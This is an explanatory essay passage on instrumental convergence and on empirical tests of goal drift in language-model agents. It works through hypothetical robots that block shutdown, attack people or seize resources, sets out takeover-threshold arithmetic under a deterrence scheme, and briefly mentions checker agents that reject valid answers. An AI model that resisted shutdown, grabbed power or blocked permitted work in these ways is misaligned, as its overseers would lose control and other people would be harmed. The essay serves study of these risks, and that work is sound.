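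*The Veto Variable* (2026) bases the pessimists' case on horizon alone. If a goal requires an agent to keep running for any length of time, shutting it down early makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, so Gallow's finding that random desires produce only modest biases does not weaken it. In the table, too, the gain from blocking shutdown is never zero. But for one cup, blocking sets the agent back more than it helps, and an agent can be willing to give up something to avoid shutdown without being willing to do whatever it takes.

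The argument also applies only to goals that need this particular agent. A robot whose goal is to get more coffee delivered, whoever brings it, has a reason to help its owner switch it off and replace it with a faster one. Bostrom makes a similar point about software that can copy itself or move between machines. Preserving its goal may matter far more to it than keeping any one machine running, so it might accept replacement by a copy of itself but resist replacement by a machine with a different goal.

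### Where extra resources stop helping

A long horizon gives an agent a reason to survive, but how much it wants to acquire depends on what each further unit of resources adds. Suppose *R* units raise its chance of completing some task to

1 − e^(−*R*)

The first unit then gives it a 63 per cent chance, the second raises this to 86 per cent and the third to 95. If success is worth 1 and each unit costs *k*, the agent stops when a little more would add less than it costs. At that point e^(−*R*) equals *k*, so the agent stops at

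*R* = ln(1/*k*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At *k* = 0.01 it stops after 4.6 units, with a 99 per cent chance of success. At *k* = 0.0001 it stops after 9.2 units, with a 99.99 per cent chance. Resources have become a hundred times cheaper, and the agent takes only twice as many.

Other goals have no ceiling. An agent might value its resources in direct proportion to their amount, *R*. Or each added unit might be worth less than the one before while the total value never reaches a maximum, as with ln(1 + *R*).

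| Value of *R* units | Taken at *k* = 1.5 | At *k* = 0.01 | At *k* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded: 1 − e^(−*R*) | 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Open-ended, diminishing: ln(1 + *R*) | 0 | 99 | 9,999 |
| Open-ended, proportional: *R* | 0 | no limit | no limit |

The proportional agent never stops acquiring resources while *k* is below 1, whereas the diminishing one always stops at some point, even though its goal is open-ended. Where it stops depends heavily on the price. If resources become a hundred times cheaper, it takes about a hundred times as many. So Olds's trading system need not seek capital without limit. If its own trades start to move prices against it, each extra dollar of capital earns less than the last, and it may reach a point where raising more isn't worth the trouble.

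### The pessimists' case at its strongest

Pessimists argue that goals which look bounded usually contain something open-ended, and that resources will become easy to acquire. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which sets out to show that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. Omohundro later gives the example of a robot rewarded for winning as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess books and tutors. Since its goal gives no weight to anything else, Omohundro expects it to break into computers and rob banks. It should also prefer to acquire resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them first.

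In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro extended this to space, time, matter and energy, which help with "almost all goals". The chess robot robs people without any grudge against them and has no reason to care whom it hurts.

Bostrom argues that it does not follow from a machine's lack of social rivals that it would be content with modest resources. People often seek wealth far beyond their basic needs to gain status, friends and mates. A machine without an evolved drive for status may still accumulate resources because its plans call for them, since advanced technology could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal. Even an agent that cared only about what happened on one planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences around it and to calculate better ways of running it.

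More recently, the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book contrasts a diver's wish for oxygen with the wish to improve the world (*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*). The diver will fight to reach the surface if the air supply fails but doesn't hoard canisters at home. The wish to improve the world has no such limit, so a person who has both wishes is insatiable overall. An AI system with dozens of bounded preferences and one open-ended one would also be insatiable. So would a system that could never be quite certain it had succeeded, or one that wanted to protect something forever. Even a machine that wanted only to paint one car red might build defences to keep anyone from ever painting it blue.

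The effect of a single open-ended preference depends on how much an agent must give up to acquire each unit of resources. Suppose an agent puts 99 per cent of its weight on the bounded goal in the table and 1 per cent on the proportional one. If it must give up 0.02 in value for each unit, it stops after 4.6 units, because the open-ended part of its goal returns only 0.01 per unit. If it gives up less than 0.01, it never stops. The argument from one insatiable preference is therefore sound if resources become easy enough to acquire, and Bostrom expects them to. Once an agent can build a self-copying probe that can reach other stars, a single launch could eventually give it the resources of a large part of the universe.

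An agent that can be satisfied may still need a lot of resources. *If Anyone Builds It* describes one that would be content with a few solar systems. It would start on Earth, and the most direct way to get the rest might be to strip the planet, killing people without intending to harm them. It might also regard people as dangerous because they could build a rival.

Heylighen objects that these scenarios assume a single overriding goal. Evolved agents have many values, and Heylighen expects truly intelligent machines to be similarly flexible, with no single value dominating the others. In their companion, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise, since the more goals an agent has, the more likely it is that one of them can't be satisfied. Both can be right about different mixtures of values. Adding values that more resources can fully satisfy doesn't restrain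 an open-ended one. An additional value limits acquisition only if acquisition would damage something the agent cares about or use means needed to satisfy that value.

### What the seeking uses up

Acquiring resources also takes time that an agent could have spent on its goal, which economists call an *opportunity cost*. Suppose the chess robot has a hundred days and can play one game a day, or spend a day improving its equipment so that it can play 10 per cent more games on every later day. If it improves its equipment for 89 days and plays for the last 11, it plays about 53,000 games, the most it can, instead of the 100 it would play without any improvements. With only ten days, it should play from the start.

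The robot spends most of the hundred days improving its equipment, as if that were its only goal, but its plan includes a date to stop. That date comes sooner if improvements don't build on each other. If each day of work adds only a tenth of a game to the daily total, the robot stops improving after 45 days. If there is no last day, it may never stop. With growth of 10 per cent a day and a discount factor above about 0.91, it would always gain by putting off its first game until tomorrow, so it would never play. No real process grows at that rate forever, but the example shows that opportunity cost reliably limits investment only when an agent has a deadline or diminishing returns.

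Omohundro's own theory includes a limit on seeking resources. A rational system should divide its resources among tasks so that a little more would help each one equally. If an extra hour of chess practice is worth more to a chess-playing robot than an extra hour of raising money, the robot should practise.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that a claim about what promotes a goal is incomplete until we know the alternative. Whatever their goals, almost anyone might have a reason to cook and eat people *rather than* eat poison, but this is only worrying if they are likely to face that choice. Similarly, almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none, but few agents will have to choose between the two. The worrying claim is that almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with moderate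 ones, and Sharadin thinks this is plainly false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

This is a good objection to the claim that *almost any* goal calls for extreme resources, but it is less reassuring about the goals that companies might give machines. Buying gum right now is about as short-term as a goal can be, and has about as little use for extra resources. A machine that had to keep a shop stocked with gum for fifty years would have uses for money that the customer doesn't, such as insuring the shop and buying out a failing supplier. A moderate amount might still be enough, but we would have to compare what the extra money adds with what it takes to get it, as for any other goal.

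An attempt to gain power may also provoke opposition. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador argued that a robot which killed people would face retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" at least as well armed. He compared Russell's killer coffee robot to someone who, when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, gives the correct but unnatural answer of 642 and −638. Russell found the protector robots terrifying, and Bengio took the worry to be that they would carry weapons and might have faulty goals.

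The risk of retaliation discourages a robot with a short list of deliveries far more than one with a long list. Suppose the robot can block the switch only by attacking somebody, which may provoke others into stopping it before it delivers any cups. If they fail, it delivers every cup. Ignoring any other drawbacks, attacking increases the expected number of deliveries for a robot with one cup to deliver only if the chance that others stop it is below 1 per cent. The limit is 2 per cent for three deliveries, 37 per cent for a hundred, and 90 per cent for a thousand. Without an attack, a robot with a thousand deliveries would probably be switched off long before it finished, so it has little to lose by attacking.

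This suggests a more peaceful remedy than protector robots. If people lowered the chance of a switch-off before each delivery from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the robot with a hundred cups would gain from an attack only if the chance of retaliation were below 0.5 per cent. But people would have to give up most of their use of the switch.

Rivals of similar strength may also limit acquisition. Bostrom accepts that an agent facing such rivals may often find expansion not worthwhile, especially if others have already taken the resources within reach. The same applies to an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily. Bostrom's prediction of unlimited acquisition is mainly about an agent with no serious opponents.

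### Useful, but not pursued

None of these limits requires the agent to care about anyone else. Thorstad points out that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest to one of them, so an agent may find power useful and still not seek it. Pessimists would also have to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity in exchange for power. Thorstad separates three claims, the first two of which Bostrom's definition joins:

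- *Goal realization*: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps between these claims with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he pursues it enough to hope for a monthly salary. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people seek control over all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find it unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

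Money would help both Omohundro's chess robot and Thorstad, but only the robot would rob a bank to get it, because it has no other values to hold it back. Omohundro would not dispute this, and recommends adding concern for others to a system's goals, along with laws to restrain it. The bank example shows that the pessimists' argument must assume an AI system's other values will be missing or too weak, but it doesn't refute that argument.

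Thorstad describes two ways in which they could be too weak. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent attaches far too little importance to some kinds of human disempowerment. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of achieving a goal worth 1, and could make success certain by taking power. Taking power would then raise the expected value of its goal by 0.7. The agent will refrain if it counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 0.8, but will go ahead if it counts the loss as only 0.5.

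In *rapid swamping*, an agent counts human disempowerment as a loss, but it values some other goal so much that success at that goal can outweigh the loss. A fixed penalty for disempowerment can always restrain the agent if the goal is bounded, but only within a limit if the goal is open-ended. If the penalty is 100, a bounded goal worth at most 1 can never outweigh it, while a goal that gains 1 from each unit of resources will outweigh it once taking power would bring more than 100 extra units.

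Pessimists doubt that developers can reliably give a system values that are strong enough and cover the right things. Omohundro expects that a machine designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code would build another machine to do the work instead. An agent with an aversion to robbing banks might likewise get the money in a way its designers never thought to rule out.

Thorstad mentions another agent that learned an unintended goal, besides the one that collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers trained it to harvest trees where there were plenty of them. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and when they moved it to a new environment, it cut down the forest. Thorstad considers such failures much too small to support a prediction of catastrophe. But this one fits the pessimists' worry in one respect. Like the system trained to run a simulated company, the agent had no reason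 during training to learn when to stop.

A powerful enough agent might spare people even if it cared about them very little, because doing so could take so little of its resources. A commenter on the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources and be almost certain that humanity would never seriously inconvenience it. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion text replies that an agent with no preference at all for sparing people would not give up even that much. It adds that many humans care about chimpanzees and actively protect them, yet both chimpanzee species are endangered because people also want land and wood.

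The chimpanzee example is a useful warning, but people compete with chimpanzees for scarce land, so protecting the animals means giving up land that people want. The commenter has in mind an agent with far more than Earth's resources. An agent still confined to Earth is closer to the human position, because people and their land make up a large share of everything it could use. A slight concern for people might therefore fail to protect them early on but be enough later, if they survive that long.

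### Restraint that depends on cost

Planned subgoals do respond to the drawbacks of pursuing them, as optimists say. But if an agent leaves people alone only because interfering has too many drawbacks, it will interfere once those drawbacks shrink enough.

When a unit of resources costs 1.5, none of the three agents in the table takes any, so someone who watched them for a year at that cost could not tell them apart. When the cost falls to 0.0001, one takes about 9 units, another takes 9,999 and the third never stops taking more. Their restraint during that year was evidence of the cost they faced, not of their goals. Similarly, the robot with a hundred cups to deliver will leave people alone while it puts the chance of fatal retaliation at 50 per cent, but will attack when that chance drops to 30 per cent, even though its goal is the same.

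As an agent becomes more capable, it is likely to find ways to get what it wants with less effort and less risk of retaliation. Good conduct by a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, unless we know that the weak agent passed up something it could have had with little effort or risk. Bostrom's machine that cooperates only while cooperation yields the most digits of pi is an extreme case.

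A rigid motive would be safer here. An animal with an inherited reluctance to attack its neighbours might hold back even when an attack would succeed, just as the pigeons kept pecking even when pecking lost them food. Such persistence is worrying in a drive for resources, but it would be reassuring in a drive for restraint. People want a machine to stop pursuing power whenever power stops being useful, but to keep its concern for people even when that concern becomes inconvenient. Concern for people therefore has to be part of the machine's final goal, because a planned subgoal lasts only as long as it is useful.

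In the debate, LeCun said that laws give people an instrumental subgoal, "don't steal", which they adopt to avoid punishment. By his own account of the coffee robot, such a subgoal should disappear once punishment is no longer a threat. He also said that machines will be easier to control than people because designers can change their objectives directly. That may be true, but the optimists' case would then depend on how well designers can choose and instil final goals, and no longer on how readily planners abandon subgoals.

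Developers could also try to deter an AI system from misbehaving by giving it something to lose. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this to hunger. Almost anybody would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure that people can get food honestly. If an AI system has developed an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, such as one for high scores, its developers could satisfy it as long as they do not catch the system undermining their control.

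Suppose a system whose wishes all take few resources to satisfy would get 99 per cent of what it could want this way, and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that its developers will keep their promise. It then expects to gain from a takeover only if it puts its chance of success above 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. If it thinks the chance that they will keep their promise is only 50 per cent, the threshold falls to about 50 per cent, so the developers' honesty matters as much as their generosity. If the system also had an open-ended wish, that wish would remain unsatisfied, and the system might give it more attention once the others were met. A system that was sure of winning would be above any threshold its developers could set, and Redwood Research expects the arrangement to become unreliable once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

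## Tests on language-model agents

The coffee robot and the chess robot are imaginary, so they calculate as well as each example requires. Most real AI agents are language models, which learn to continue text and then to follow instructions. Such an agent acts by writing a command, such as an order to buy shares. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the *context*, the text the model reads before its next move. The context normally begins with a *system prompt*, in which the developer sets the agent's goal. A few researchers have given these agents a subgoal, made it useless, and recorded whether the agents dropped it.

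### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, in mazes drawn with text symbols. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. The researchers instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and told it that a key opens a locked door.

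When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model had to work out from the maze that the key was now useless. It still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, so *r* was about 0.83 in the earlier notation. Schwartz's pigeons held back far less often, but the two tasks have little in common.

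About 97 per cent of the model's moves in the mazes without a door were optimal. Of the others, 75 per cent took it towards the key. This suggests that the key attracted the model even when the model didn't collect it, though we don't know what figure to expect by chance. In a small maze, the model may have few wrong moves to choose from.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress, as they do in many games. If so, picking up the key was closer to a habit triggered by a cue than to a planned subgoal. The instructions may have contributed by stressing that the key has to come before the door. The researchers also gave the model little time to reason, and more time might have prevented some of the detours.

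In another set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model took the key in 67 per cent of runs. This is weaker evidence that a subgoal outlived its purpose than the earlier figure of 17 per cent, because taking the key added no steps. A perfect planner would be indifferent between the paths, and a planner that chose at random would pick up the key half the time. A slight preference for keys could explain the other 17 percentage points. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs and in 75.5 per cent of runs in matching mazes without a key, a difference that could easily be chance.

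*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the older experiment with the key-collecting agent that Thorstad mentioned. The agent learned entirely from reward, which it received for each chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

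Training could produce such an agent for the same reason it could make the simulated company's system love money. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that as long as keys are scarce, an agent that also values keys behaves almost exactly like one that values only chests. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, had a written explanation of what keys were for and usually acted on it.

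### Profit first, emissions later

Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of intrinsification using money, a more worrying subgoal than a key. Each agent managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market, with the final goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. First, it had to maximise profit until the whole fund managed $5 billion, enough to take part in large environmental investments. After that, it had to ignore profit, invest in low-emission companies and sell its high-emission shares.

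The agent had to check for itself whether the fund had reached $5 billion. The researchers had secretly fixed when this would happen, so the profit phase lasted 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 quarters regardless of what the agent did. They then observed the agent for ten more quarters. High-emission shares typically grew by around 10 per cent a quarter and low-emission shares by 1 or 2 per cent, so an agent couldn't pursue both goals at once.

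Arike and colleagues measured two kinds of goal drift, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for *wrong buying* is the proportion of available money the agent put into low-emission shares in a baseline run with no profit phase, minus the proportion it put there in the run being scored. If those proportions are 80 per cent and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. The score for *failing to sell* is the proportion of the final portfolio still in high-emission companies, minus the same proportion in the baseline run.

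The tests covered four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All of them drifted more after longer profit phases, though by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong purchase in 240 runs, half of which included emails and news articles urging it to return to pursuing profit. It drifted slightly by failing to sell, but only in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without such messages.

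The agents that had to switch from profit to emissions all had forceful instructions, yet three of the four models still drifted substantially. In a separate test with no profit phase, the researchers used only emails and articles to push agents off their goal. Agents with an ordinary prompt scored 0.25 to 0.37 for wrong buying when their goal was low emissions, and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a similarly forceful reminder that this was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

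Failing to sell was consistently a bigger problem than buying wrongly. Without the messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost perfectly after the switch but kept more and more of its old shares as the profit phase grew longer. The coffee robot also didn't revive the person it had disabled after the delivery, but it had no reason to. The trading agent's final goal and an explicit instruction both required it to sell.

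Part of the increase with longer phases may be arithmetic. Suppose an agent buys perfectly after the switch but never sells, has the same amount to invest every quarter, and trades in a market where prices don't change. Ten quarters after a two-quarter profit phase, its old shares make up 2/12 of the portfolio, or 17 per cent. After a 16-quarter phase they make up 62 per cent, and after a 64-quarter phase 86 per cent. The agent is equally unwilling to sell in all three cases, but its score is about five times as high after the longest phase as after the shortest. This arithmetic does not apply to wrong buying.

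At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. In runs without emails or articles, models that had drifted nearly always described a mixture of profit and low emissions, and only GPT-4o mini ever named profit alone. In one run, GPT-4o noticed while answering that it still held heavy emitters and proposed selling them. Similarly, the people who earned too many jokes stopped sooner after somebody asked how many they wanted.

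### The pull of the agent's own record

Language models tend to continue patterns in their context. By the end of a long profit phase, the context holds dozens of examples of the agent buying high-emission shares. Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying these examples, so they altered the record of the profit phase to test this.

They first replaced it with one meaningless token (a word or piece of a word), repeated to keep the text the same length. Most drift scores fell well below their original levels, so distance from the system prompt was probably not the main cause. They then kept the market updates but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and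 the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense can't place a proper order, so this version measures copying in general more than attachment to profit.

Swapping the records had a similar effect. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never bought wrongly after its own profit phases, sometimes did so after one of GPT-4o mini's. Again, most of the differences were not significant. When the researchers deleted the record but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer rose noticeably with the length of the profit phase. The agents could evidently deal with a large portfolio of unsuitable shares when they had no record of buying them.

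Repetition strengthens this persistence, as it does a habit, but the persistence is much easier to remove. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes changes that disappear in a fresh conversation from lasting ones that training has built into the model. Nobody retrained the trading agents during the experiment, so a fresh conversation would have begun with no trace of the profit phase. The intrinsification that worries safety researchers would presumably have to last beyond a single conversation.

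### Newer models

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading experiment between December 2025 and February 2026. They tested GPT-4o mini again, along with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran Gemini and Claude with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

Menon and colleagues also reversed the goals, so that the agent had to cut emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then pursue profit for ten. Because the temporary subgoal no longer involved acquiring a resource, the results are less relevant to acquisitiveness, but the experiment is still a fair test of whether an agent can let a subgoal go. The portfolio was scored afresh each quarter, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a score of zero.

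GPT-4o mini often kept cutting emissions after the switch. The newer models consistently identified profit as the new goal, and most of them had low drift scores over the last ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the exceptions after the 32-quarter phase. In one run, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was its sole objective and called two slow-growing green shares "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because nobody had told it to sell, although its instructions required it to use all its money, including existing investments.

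This model failed at the last step in the earlier list of what an agent needs in order to drop a subgoal. It had registered that the emissions target was complete and worked out that the shares were reducing profit, but it didn't act on that judgment. We could miss this failure if we test an agent by asking it what its goal is.

The newer models did worse when they inherited another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the 32-quarter phase and the next ten quarters, then gave its full record to another model. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift score to zero within ten quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they did not sell the green ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku had made the same mistake in the older study with the goals reversed, so a bias toward profit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

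In another version, the researchers replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently continued with the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

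Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put the sickest patients first until 5 p.m. and insured patients first after that. All the models they tested recognised the change and followed it to varying degrees. This version is harder to interpret, because an agent that keeps treating the sickest patients first may be objecting to the new rule rather than failing to give up the old one.

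### Tools that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested the most recent models in these experiments. It gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools for scheduling tasks. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and the working group changed without warning. The agent's goal stayed the same and only its usual means failed, so this tests whether agents are sensitive to the relation between action and outcome. It resembles the omission test on mice more than the devaluation test.

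The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed over 25 turns when the tools they had been using kept working, and when the only working tools were a group that had never worked before.

| Model | Same tools still work | Only untried or previously useless tools work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

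Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and MiMo, often stuck to a routine even when it left out the only tools that worked. GPT-5.5 rarely did so. It usually called the working tools, but in about half of the turns it also called the other two groups. Ye counts these extra calls against GPT-5.5's accuracy, though they may have been sensible. A task still counted as complete if the agent also tried tools that failed, so calling all three groups was a low-risk precaution against the next unannounced change.

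A short extra instruction to reuse whatever had just worked, and to switch after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's accuracy score from 0.14 to 0.86. Ye calculates this score by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working tools after each change. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models hardly improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow the changes closely, but they did not do so by default.

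### Short tasks and borrowed goals

All these tests are short by current standards. A maze run ended after at most 30 steps, and the longest trading runs were a little over 140,000 tokens long. In 2025, agents could complete engineering tasks that take a human expert about an hour. Arike and colleagues already thought their test was too simple for the best models at the time, and advised against using it to compare future ones. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

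An agent that finishes a day's work must take up and drop many subgoals, since it would never finish if it kept repeating completed steps. This is indirect evidence that current agents can drop subgoals when that helps them finish. But a task with a checkable answer is usually scored only on whether the answer is right. If an agent kept access rights or computing time that it no longer needed, its score might not change. The trading agents made this kind of mistake more often than they actively pursued the wrong goal.

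Developers also divide long tasks among several agents, which can turn a temporary subgoal into one agent's permanent role. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents assigned to check answers that reject ones already meeting the task's requirements, because they put too much weight on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. The paperclip maker that never stopped counting had the same fault, but here the extra checks make more work for the other agents.

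A more basic limitation is where the goals came from. The trading agent's goal of low emissions came from its prompt, unlike a rat's hunger, which natural selection produced. Nothing suggests that the agent valued low emissions for their own sake. The researchers had also written the change of goal into the prompt, so the agent only had to notice that the fund had reached $5 billion and follow the next instruction. It did not have to work out that more profit would no longer help to cut emissions. The maze with a useless key did require that kind of reasoning, but only about a few steps.

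So an agent that switches correctly may just be good at following instructions, and one that doesn't may be bad at it. We can't learn much from either result about how an agent would pursue a long-term goal of its own, if it kept that goal between conversations and worked out for itself how to achieve it. Such an agent might drop subgoals more easily, because it would understand why it had adopted them. Or it might correctly hold on to resources because they could be useful decades later.

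### A devaluation test for machines

Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty by training a behaviour into a model and then removing the behaviour's purpose, as psychologists do with rats. Schulz and Scheuber have designed such an experiment, but nobody has run it yet. They are interested in whether compulsive behaviour in people results from weak goal-directed control or from excessively strong habits.

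The experimenters would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to respond to cues, one briefly and the other at length. They would then make the reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies that it no longer counts. Finally, they would present the cues again without feedback and see whether each copy still responded. They would also test whether each copy knew which response earned which reward, and would disable the part of the network that links cues directly to responses.

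| Test | If goal-directed control is weak | If habit is too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and long training | Both copies keep responding | Only the copy with long training keeps responding |
| Knowledge of what each response earns | Impaired | Intact |
| Disabling the link from cue to response | Agent keeps responding | Agent stops |

The mice that kept pressing a lever for a drink they no longer wanted fit the right-hand column, and so does the effect of silencing part of the brain.

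A language model, unlike a mouse, may have read about these experiments. It might keep responding after long training only because that is what usually happens in the accounts it has read. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore give an untrained copy a written account of the training and test it in the same way. If this copy behaved like the trained one, researchers could not tell whether the trained copy had formed a habit or was imitating one. The effect of disabling part of the network is harder to imitate, because the text that the model reads stays the same. But that test works only if researchers can find separate parts of the network for habits and for planning, which may not exist.

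If the copy with long training kept responding, could correctly report what its responses earned, and stopped once the link was disabled, repeated reward would have turned a planned action into a habit in a machine. Finding out whether the reward had become a final goal would require a further test, such as blocking the trained response and seeing whether the agent looked for another way to earn the now worthless reward.
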